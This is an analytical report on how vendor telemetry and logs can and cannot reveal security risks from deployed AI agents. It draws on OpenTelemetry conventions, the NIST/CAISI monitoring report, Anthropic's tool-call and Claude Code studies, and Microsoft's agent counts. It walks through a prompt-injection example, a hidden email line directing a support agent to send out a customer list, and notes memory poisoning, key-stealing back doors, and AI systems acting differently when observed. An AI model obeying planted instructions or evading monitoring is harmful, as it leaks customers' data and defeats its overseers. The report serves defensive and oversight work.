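# Using vendor telemetry from deployed AI agents to assess security risks

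## What vendors can record about a deployed agent

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for instance by running code, querying a database or sending a message. Companies that sell models, agent software and security products keep telemetry on agents, meaning automatic records of a system's use, such as logs of requests, actions and alerts. In 2025 and 2026, several of these companies published counts, attack breakdowns and case reports drawn from their telemetry, and much of the public evidence about attacks on working agents comes from such publications. Each company records only part of an agent's work, so what a published figure can show depends on which part its publisher recorded.

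A model vendor, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs the AI model and receives the requests that customers' software sends to it. A platform vendor, such as Microsoft, supplies the software or cloud on which customers build and run agents. A security vendor monitors its customers' devices, accounts or networks to protect them. The identity provider (the service that checks sign-ins and grants permissions) and the customer who put the agent to work also hold records. "Deployed" here means in working use. An agent under test can reach live systems by accident and leave similar records, but a count of customers' agents should exclude it because no customer put it to work there.

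### One task, five records

Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask where her parcel is, and the shop's support agent reads the email, looks up her record and replies. The model cannot open a mailbox itself. The shop's software sends it a prompt with the shop's instructions and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call. A tool call is a request to use one tool, in this case the one that reads mail. The software carries out the request and puts the email's text into the next prompt. The model then returns a tool call for the customer record, and after that a third containing the finished reply. The software sends a final prompt confirming that the reply was sent, and the model ends the task.

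To answer one email, the agent made four requests to the model and three tool calls, all in one session (the linked series of steps an agent takes on one task). A vendor could truthfully publish any of these three counts as its volume of agent activity.

| Party | What it can record of the task | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The shop's instructions; the email and the customer record, once they enter the prompt; each tool call and its arguments; the result the shop's software reports | Whether the software really did what it reported; an approval given outside the prompt; what happened to the parcel |
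| Platform vendor | The agent's configuration and owner; its connections to the mailbox and the database; the time and outcome of each run | Agents built on other platforms; what connected systems did afterwards; message text, where the customer has switched off content logging |
| Identity provider | The account that signed in, when and from where; the permissions it held | Why the agent wanted the record; whether agent or employee acted, if both use one account |
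| Security vendor | Processes on the shop's machines; files they touched; the addresses, times and volumes of network traffic | Text inside encrypted connections; machines without its software; agents that run wholly in someone else's cloud |
| Customer | The email, the reply, the database entry, any complaint or refund that follows | The inner workings of the vendors' services; the same attack on other shops |

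Few large companies fit in only one row of the table. Microsoft, for example, sells a platform, an identity service and security products, so it can in principle combine records that smaller firms would hold separately.

The model vendor's records are the easiest to overrate. They contain the most detailed text of any party's, since everything the model reads must pass through the prompt, but the vendor learns about the outside world only through the shop's software. If the software returns "sent", the vendor logs "sent", whether or not the email was sent. The vendor also receives the task as four separate requests and may be unable to link them into one session, a limit Anthropic met in its study of one million tool calls. The identity provider cannot distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's when the agent works through her account, which is the main argument for giving each agent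 its own identity.

Now suppose the email contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. If the agent does so, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, meaning that someone planted text in material the agent reads and the agent followed it as an instruction. The attack is possible because the model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as text in the same prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an early benchmark, InjecAgent, on which an agent built on a leading model of its time followed planted instructions in about a quarter of test cases. Because the test cases were prepared attacks, this figure doesn't show how often a real mailbox contains one.

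A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model do what its safeguards forbid, for example by posing as a security tester to get help with a break-in. The evidence is in prompts sent from the attacker's account, which the model vendor can close. The planted email appears in the traffic of an innocent shop, so closing that account would punish the victim. Other parties may see nothing odd, because the agent had permission to read customer records and send mail. The identity provider logs two permitted acts, and the security vendor logs one more encrypted connection to the usual mail server.

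### The fields of a useful log entry

An investigator who arrives at the shop a month later needs to know which agent acted, when, and for whom, which tool it used and with what arguments, what the tool returned, and whether anybody approved the step. The closest thing to a common format for these records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that writes shared formats for software telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes what a span should contain when software creates or calls an agent ("GenAI" is short for generative AI).

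| Field | Value for the shop's look-up | Place in the shared conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | Part of every span |
| Agent | support-agent, version 1.4 | Identifier, name and version, if available |
| Person it acts for | The support clerk on duty | No agent field |
| Tool | Customer look-up | Tool name |
| Arguments | The sender's email address | A field for the call's arguments |
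| Result | One record found | A field for the result, another for the type of error |
| Approval | None needed; for the reply, the clerk's consent at 09:14:52 | No agent field |

TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, observes that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. A programmer can trace a bug without those fields, but an auditor would ask for them first, because they are needed to establish whether the shop's agent was allowed to send mail.

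Existing agent logs often lack the information needed to check security rules. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, describe a study that replayed stored agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. A rule such as "no outgoing mail after reading a stranger's message, unless a person has approved it" requires both the order of events and the approval. Without them, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model write a fuller record whenever information moves between the agent's prompt, its memory and the outside world. Each record would contain the time, the session, the responsible person or account, the approval and the number of times the agent has used that approval. It would also contain a hash of the previous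 record (a short fingerprint computed from its content), so that a later deletion would break the chain of hashes. The software must write the record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

An approval field can also mislead. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" while the action behind it changes a production database directly. The log would show that the person approved the action, although they had agreed to something else. The paper is a list of threats compiled with the help of generative AI, so it shows that this mismatch is conceivable but not how common it is. A careful log would still store the text the approver saw alongside the command that ran.

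The shared conventions are loose even about what they cover. The record of an agent's invocation has only two unconditionally required fields: the type of operation and the model's provider. The agent and session identifiers are required only where they apply or are available, so a fully conforming log may not identify the agent. The provider field is a best guess, because many companies offer their models through the same interface as OpenAI's and the logging software may enter the wrong provider. Recording prompts, outputs and the shop's standing instructions is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. In the parcel case, the default record would show that an agent ran, which model it used, how long it ran and how much text it processed, but not the line planted in the email.

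The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field and the first conventions for MCP, a protocol through which agents connect to tools. In June 2026, version 1.42 moved all the GenAI material to a separate repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that this repository still marked the conventions as under development and had made no official release by 21 August. Software that emits version 1.36 or older is supposed to keep doing so by default. A platform vendor that searches its customers' logs for the new provider field will therefore miss customers who still use the old one, and it won't be able to tell from the total that they are missing.

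Customers do not have to rely entirely on vendors' logs, however. According to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code can emit records in this format with session, model and tool names. A customer that collects these records itself can compare them with the vendor's account of the same session.

### What encryption, deletion and contracts remove

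Encryption in transit hides text from anyone between sender and receiver. The security vendor watching the shop's network can log that a machine exchanged forty kilobytes with a model vendor at 09:14, but to read the exchange it needs software on the machine or a gateway that the shop allows to decrypt traffic. The model vendor can normally still read the text, because its servers have to decrypt a prompt to process it. If a customer encrypts stored logs with keys that only the customer holds, the platform vendor may be unable to search the agent history it stores.

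Deleting records early can leave a vendor unable to trace a later attack to its source. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. If the vendor deletes prompts after thirty days and the agent acts on the memory after forty, the log will show the theft but not the page that caused it. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant part of a session for as long as any memory derived from it survives, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete data quickly.

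Some customers go further and sign contracts that forbid the vendor to retain any of their text. Depending on the terms, the vendor may still run an automatic check as each request passes through, and perhaps keep a count of what the check flagged. But if researchers describe a new attack in June, the vendor cannot search May's traffic for it. The customers who insist on such terms are probably those with the most sensitive data, which would also make them more attractive targets. Keeping hashes in place of text is a partial remedy, because an investigator who already has a malicious email can check whether its hash appears in the log, though this would miss a reworded copy.

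Even when records survive, the company holding them may not be free to share them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites Pratt and Tanjaya on two legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing.

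All these losses show up as missing data, which is easy to misread. According to a post on the OpenTelemetry project blog (2026), an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Likewise, if a vendor may not keep some customers' text, a month without alerts from them is no evidence that attackers left them alone.

### From raw log to published figure

Before data from the shop's log appears in a vendor's annual report, the vendor decides what to collect, what to filter out, how to classify the rest, how to add it up, and which totals to publish. An example with invented numbers shows how much each decision can change the result.

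Suppose customers' agents make a million tool calls in a month. Contracts and settings keep 300,000 out of the vendor's collection. The vendor then filters out 200,000 more, because they are automatic retries, its own staff's tests or traffic in languages its classifier handles badly. Of the 500,000 that remain, 100 really do carry planted instructions. The classifier, usually itself an AI model, catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless calls, which makes about 500 false alarms. The vendor now has 590 alerts, and about 15 per cent of them are real:

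90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 0.15

Most alerts from a classifier that errs once in a thousand calls are wrong, because real attacks are so much rarer than harmless calls. Here, 500 of the 590 flagged calls were harmless. The 90 real cases may belong to 40 sessions at 12 customers and trace back to 6 emails that one attacker sent in bulk. The vendor could therefore truthfully publish "590 suspected attacks flagged", "90 confirmed injections", "12 customers targeted" or "6 campaigns" from the same log, though the first would be false without the word "suspected". None of these figures includes the 10 attacks that the classifier missed or any attacks among the half-million calls that never reached it.

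To compare any of these counts with last year's or with another vendor's, a reader needs the denominator, such as the number of calls examined or agents deployed. Ninety injections in 500,000 examined calls is a rate of 0.018 per cent. Without the number of calls, ninety injections could mean that attacks are common or very rare. If the number of agents tripled over the year and the number of attacks doubled, the average agent faced fewer attacks even though the total rose.

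Better software will not always reveal a user's intent, because a hired security tester and a thief may type the same request. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises patterns across many conversations, acknowledging that it cannot establish for certain what a user intended. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and fine detail. This trade-off hurts security work, because a vendor that publishes only large groups of conversations will tend to leave out the rare ones, where a new attack would first show up. Clio's developers warn too that its patterns may not carry over to AI systems with different capabilities and users. Finally, the vendor decides what to publish, and it has products to sell and a reputation to protect.

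Vendors publish usage data, attack-attempt data and incident data, which measure different things. Usage data record what agents did, such as the three tool calls made by the shop's agent. Attack-attempt data record what somebody tried, or what a detector flagged as an attempt, such as the white-on-white line in the email, and they include attempts that failed. Incident data record what an investigation found had gone wrong, such as the customer list reaching a stranger. Each can change without the others. Recorded attempts rise when a vendor ships a better detector, reported incidents rise when a law requires companies to report them, and usage can grow tenfold with no change in either. A participant in CAISI's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If so, incident counts partly reflect what journalists chose to cover.

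Surveys, unlike telemetry, collect people's beliefs. When a firm asks 500 security managers whether an agent caused an incident at their company last year, it hears only from those who chose to answer, and each decides what counts as an "agent" or an "incident". Surveys can cover things no log contains, such as money lost or a decision to abandon a project. They can't reveal an attack that nobody noticed, but telemetry sometimes can if the text is still available to search. A percentage of survey respondents is not comparable to a percentage of sessions.

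### The NIST report on monitoring

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to learn what practitioners find hard about monitoring deployed AI systems. Two were by invitation, one with 33 federal staff and one with 26 outside experts, and a larger one drew 157 people. (These figures add up to 216, but the report gives the total as over 250.) CAISI staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. They drafted a set of monitoring categories by hand, had three commercial AI models propose categories from the paper abstracts, used both sets to revise the draft, and tested it at the large workshop. Two reviewers then sorted every workshop statement by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are nearly, but not exactly, word for word.

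The result is six categories of monitoring, one of which is security, and a long list of gaps (underexplored topics), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, lists the lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools first among the gaps that cut across all categories, followed by an immature system for sharing information.

Rao and colleagues cite one paper's judgement that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Another paper they cite adds that developers do not know how people use their model unless the company deploying it monitors use and reports back. Logging is fragmented when a system runs across many machines, and when there are several agents, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one instant. Standard identifiers for agents are not yet mature. Participants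 also described employees who put work questions to AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot see. They pointed to a blind spot larger than any of these. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central party that sees its use. A thief who runs his agent on such a model, on his own machine, sends no prompts to any model vendor.

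The report lists only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, including the possibility that an AI system acts differently when it is under observation. It puts most of the relevant barriers, such as the lack of agreed ways to report incidents and flaws, under the general heading. If a system did act differently when observed, that would undermine telemetry, and adding log fields would not fix the problem. The report supports this concern with arguments from the literature, not with cases from deployed agents.

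The report is a well-documented collection of expert opinion. It shows which problems practitioners raised in the spring of 2025, but not how common or serious they are; its charts count excerpts and papers. It also predates most of the agent incidents of 2026. One wish from the workshops was for a common layer that would let security monitoring work across providers. The OpenTelemetry conventions are meant to become roughly that, but they still had no stable release more than a year later. Other complaints were about motive, which no format will fix. Participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and said companies had reasons to withhold information that would be useful to everyone else. CAISI also recorded, but did not try to answer, one participant's question about how anybody could trust a company's internal monitoring, given how many compliance failures there have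 been.

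## Anthropic's study of one million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, measures what customers' agents did and how closely people supervised them. The researchers did not count attacks or follow up incidents, but Anthropic has used the results in arguments about security. In a policy submission on agent security, Anthropic cites its usage research as a challenge to common assumptions about how people oversee agents, and the study ends with advice to policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

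### Single calls from many customers, whole sessions from one product

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by thousands of customers through its public API, which lets their software send requests to its model, Claude. Because Anthropic could not reliably link the calls into sessions, it analysed each one separately. Claude read each call with the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, so the record could include earlier steps but not later ones. For example, a shop's support agent might receive an email containing a planted instruction and then look up the sender's record. If the sample included that lookup, the context would contain the instruction but would not show whether the agent went on to obey it.

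Claude Code has the opposite limitation. Anthropic runs this programming agent itself and can follow a session from start to finish, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The measurements cover only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions as the work goes on. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with the same restriction, describes the excluded unattended use as a substantial share of activity. This gap matters for security because nobody is watching the unattended sessions.

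### How Claude sorts records that nobody reads

Anthropic's staff used Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, instead of reading the underlying records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) first described the system's use on chat conversations.

A Claude model reads each record and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the agent is doing, with instructions to leave out private details. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the answers. It starts with a set number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The system discards any group with too few records or too few separate accounts. Another Claude model reads a sample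 from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, and a final automatic check removes summaries that still contain private details. The system also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones, and staff see the titles, summaries and counts.

When a question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a person was involved, the system can tally the replies without clustering them. Anthropic's headline percentages are tallies of this kind, and its map of risky activities is made up of clusters.

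Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It identified the right broad category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which guides outside researchers, says the original tests did not cover questions asking Claude to judge a model's behaviour. The 94 per cent figure for topics therefore doesn't show whether a risk score is accurate.

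According to the same guidance, cluster titles sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions for writing titles slightly favour those that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. For these reasons, Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how often a harm occurs.

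Mistakes are also hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked the system their own questions. When questions were badly worded, the system sorted conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could open the conversations to check. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this had happened. The pilot excluded API customers, so it gives no outside check on the million tool calls.

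The minimum group size protects customers, but it also hides attacks. Suppose a planted instruction causes one shop's agent to make 3,000 tool calls. All 3,000 come from one customer, so if they form their own group, the system discards it. The system may instead merge them with other small groups, or k-means may place them among thousands of ordinary customer look-ups, where they barely change the average. Anthropic acknowledges that the study will not surface tasks that only a few customers perform. Misuse spread over many accounts is easier to catch by grouping. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and that Anthropic then banned the accounts. Anthropic's separate investigations of malicious accounts are more likely to find a lone intruder.

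Privacy concerns will probably push the minimum higher. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real ones. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. When they reported this, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk. In its August guidance, however, Anthropic argues that such an attack on the live system, which would require an outsider to plant conversations in the data, is too difficult to be worth the reward. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from the pilot, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues do not think this audit rules out their attack, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

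The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies.

### Risk on a scale from 1 to 10

Claude scored each tool call for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it appears to act independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for the scores in between. It relied on Claude's general judgement so that the scores could reflect considerations the researchers had not anticipated. An individual score therefore means little by itself, and Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions. It then averaged the scores within each cluster.

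| Activity (Claude's label, reworded) | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building back doors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Security exercises in stealing credentials and gaining extra permissions | 3.3 | 8.3 |
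| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The ranking is roughly as expected, with some oddities. Building back doors scores almost twice as high for risk as the exercises in stealing credentials, possibly because Claude recognised the exercises as practice. Averages also hide the isolated high-risk calls that matter here. A cluster with nine calls at risk 1 and one at risk 10 has a mean of 1.9 and would rank below the cryptocurrency traders.

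Anthropic's guide for security managers, *Zero risk isn't the job*, assesses several questions separately, starting with what untrusted content an agent reads, then what actions it can take, on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread. If an attacker could not have written or altered anything the agent reads, the guide puts its agent-specific risk near zero. A single score combines the answers, so the score of 4.4 doesn't show whether the agents that fetched medical records also read email from strangers, which a hospital would need to know first.

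### Eight thousand irreversible actions

Claude classified 80 per cent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 per cent as having apparent human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

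Anthropic calls these headline numbers reassuring, while warning that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. The 0.8 per cent looks different as a count:

0.008 × 998,481 ≈ 8,000

The sample contains about 8,000 actions that Claude labelled irreversible. Sampling error would change that count by fewer than 200 either way, but labelling errors could change it much more. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. Readers also can't convert the count into a daily number, because the post does not give the API's total traffic.

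Most of these actions were presumably harmless, since businesses routinely email customers. Reversibility is also a poor guide to theft, because an agent that copies a list of passwords leaves the original file unchanged, but the owner can't undo the disclosure. The 0.8 per cent is best read as a rough measure of how often an agent's mistake would be permanent, not of how often an attacker succeeded.

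Some of the most alarming actions may never have touched a real system. A company can test an agent on a simulated bank or password store, and if the simulation is good, the text that reaches Claude will look real. Anthropic cannot determine whether anyone executed the trades that Claude ordered, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. The sample therefore mixes deployed agents with agents that customers were still testing. For this reason, the back-door cluster should not be cited as evidence of attacks by deployed agents, although some of its calls may have been real.

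The 73 per cent is an upper bound on human involvement, because the errors that Anthropic's researchers found when they checked labels by hand ran mostly one way. When Claude reported that no person was involved, it was nearly always right. When it reported a person, it was sometimes wrong, because a transcript can contain a human's words although that human is steering nothing. An agent that moderates a forum, for instance, reads people's posts all day without taking orders from any of them. Correcting these errors would lower the figure. (One of the study's footnotes attaches the same warning to the 80 per cent, as the most that direct human oversight could amount to.)

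This bound covers only human involvement that is visible in the prompt. If a clerk reviews the agent's drafts in another program before they go out, the prompt does not show it, and Anthropic lists such hidden review among the study's limitations. Human involvement fell as tasks grew harder, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who supervise less closely.

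A further problem is that the study counts calls, so busy agents weigh more than quiet ones. Suppose a company has ten coding agents that make 500 calls each and ninety email agents that make 5 each:

10 × 500 = 5,000 calls from coding agents

90 × 5 = 450 calls from email agents

5,000 / 5,450 ≈ 92 per cent

Anthropic's percentages are shares of tool calls, so a company that wants to know what share of its agents lack supervision has to count agents. Suppose a tenth of a company's agents write code and make 92 per cent of its calls, while the rest handle email. If a programmer watched each coding agent and nobody watched the email agents, a sample of calls would show human involvement in 92 per cent of them, although 90 per cent of the agents ran unsupervised. The unsupervised agents would also be the ones that read strangers' messages all day, which is where an attacker would plant instructions.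 Anthropic says its sample over-represents work with many sequential calls, such as software engineering.

### Longer turns, fewer approvals, more interruptions

A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th also hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

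Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, and infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people grant them. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News objected to using the extreme tail as a measure of autonomy, since it may only show how extreme users behave. One asked for percentiles by cohort to control for the changing user base. That request seems fair, because an influx of beginners could keep the median stable even if longtime users' behavior changed. For comparison, *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combined Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records and found a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. A session can contain several turns, so the 94 minutes neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's 45, but both datasets show mostly short work and a very long tail.

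For security, the number of actions an agent takes between human instructions matters more than the number of minutes, because the agent may spend some of that time waiting for a test to finish. In the later session study, Anthropic found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run). These figures also come from Claude's reading of transcripts. Anthropic compared some of Claude's labels with automatic records and found that over 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Whether the user or Claude made a decision is much harder to check that way.

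In February, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

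Other explanations are possible. The graphs include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings lead beginners to approve each step.

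The interruptions also seem to have little to do with security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons refers to an attack. A user who stops an agent because it is slow might also notice it uploading a customer list, but the study has no evidence on whether this happens.

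Claude also pauses to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* presents this as a sign of how training affects the model. Asking questions should help with ambiguous requests. It is less clear that it protects against prompt injection, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's text for part of its instructions may see nothing to ask about.

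### The case against approving every action

Anthropic recommends that companies monitor agents after deployment, and that the industry develop ways to link separate requests into sessions without exposing private data. It also wants developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty, and to build products that let users see what an agent is doing and easily redirect it. It argues most firmly against rules that require a person to approve every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene.

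The February data are better evidence that step-by-step approval creates friction than that it lacks benefits. Experienced users abandon it, as one would expect if it is tedious, but the researchers did not compare the harm done with and without it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells an agent that becomes more useful the less often it stops, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

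Anthropic supplied more direct evidence six months later, when it announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default for individual users and teams. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* had already argued, based on an earlier approval figure of 93 per cent, that human review does not function as a meaningful control. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were harmless.

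In a controlled test, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers also became less attentive over time, catching about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. However, they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Programmers protecting their employer's database might do better, but probably not by enough to close the 75-percentage-point gap with the automated check.

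Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm, and serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

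This evidence strengthens the case that approving every action is a poor safeguard, at least for coding. It gives much less support to Anthropic's other claim, that experienced users keep effective control by watching and interrupting, because the testers faced a prompt and nobody measured what they would have noticed while an agent ran without prompts. By June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Approving a plan in advance, which users evidently take more seriously, wouldn't necessarily help with prompt injection either. An agent may encounter the planted text only after the user has approved the plan, while it is making the execution decisions that people mostly leave to it.

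Some practitioners rely on limits that work without anyone watching. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they supervised agents more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. One complained that following an agent too closely turned him from its user into its maintainer. Another had blocked certain directories and commands before the agent started. This is least privilege, giving an account only the permissions its task needs, and it works the same however many prompts the user has already seen. Anthropic counts restricted permissions as a safeguard but combines them with human approval in the 80 per cent figure, so the study doesn't show how many agents had such limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

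## Microsoft's counts of agents and of attacks on them

Anthropic sampled tool calls and could not tell how many agents had made them. Microsoft is better placed to count agents because customers build them on its platforms. It published a count in February 2026, and in October it published a breakdown of attacks on AI systems that customers run in its cloud. The count and the breakdown cover different products and different months, so dividing one by the other would not give an attack rate.

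### One conversation in 28 days

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, released on 10 February 2026, is a short report for company executives. Its main claim is that over 80 per cent of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, have active agents made with low-code or no-code tools, which let people describe what they want or pick it from menus instead of programming. The claim is based on telemetry from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Agent Builder for the last 28 days of November 2025.

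Microsoft calls an agent active if its owner has deployed it to production and it has had some "real activity" in the past 28 days. One exchange with a user is enough, or one run if the agent works without prompting. Microsoft gives no minimum number of agents per company, so a single active agent is presumably enough for a company to be counted. A bank with 200,000 staff would then be part of the 80 per cent if one employee published an agent that answers questions about parking permits and one colleague asked it a question in late November.

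The figure is strong evidence that most large American companies have at least one agent, and it is probably too low. It leaves out agents that customers built with Foundry and Fabric, two other Microsoft platforms, and everything built on other companies' software. It is much weaker evidence of how much work agents do, since a company with only the parking agent would count the same as one whose agent settled a million insurance claims. The figure doesn't measure security, and Microsoft did not publish what data these agents could reach or whether anyone had attacked them.

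The regional and industry figures come from the same telemetry. Europe, the Middle East and Africa account for 42 per cent of active agents, the United States for 29, Asia for 19 and the rest of the Americas for 10. Software and technology companies have 16 per cent of the agents, manufacturers 13, financial firms 11 and retailers 9. Microsoft introduces these numbers by saying that adoption is accelerating across regions. A single 28-day window can't show that, because it takes at least two windows to measure growth and three to measure acceleration. Agent use probably did grow in 2025, but *Cyber Pulse* contains no earlier count for comparison.

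### What security leaders said about their staff

*Cyber Pulse* also claims that 29 per cent of employees have used agents for work that their employer has not approved. This figure comes from an online survey rather than telemetry, according to a footnote in *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, the Microsoft post that launched the report. Microsoft commissioned the survey from Hypothesis Group, a research firm, which questioned 1,725 data security leaders in ten countries between 16 July and 11 August 2025. The respondents were chief information security officers, or managers close to that rank, at organisations with at least 500 staff. The firm excluded schools, governments and non-profits.

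The people who answered were leaders, although a Microsoft press feature is headlined "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work". The 29 per cent could mean that 29 per cent of leaders believe some of their staff do this, or that leaders, on average, put the share of staff at 29 per cent. On the first reading, the true share of employees might be tiny. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the write-up of the survey, doesn't include the figure, so it can't show which reading is right. The only 29 per cent in it is the share of decision-makers who name poor integration with other tools as a top problem. Its closest finding is that 38 per cent of decision-makers are concerned about employees using agents without approval or oversight.

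On either reading, the leaders were estimating something that staff had reason to hide from them, so the 29 per cent is a poor estimate of how much unapproved use there is. Such use does exist, as participants in CAISI's workshops reported.

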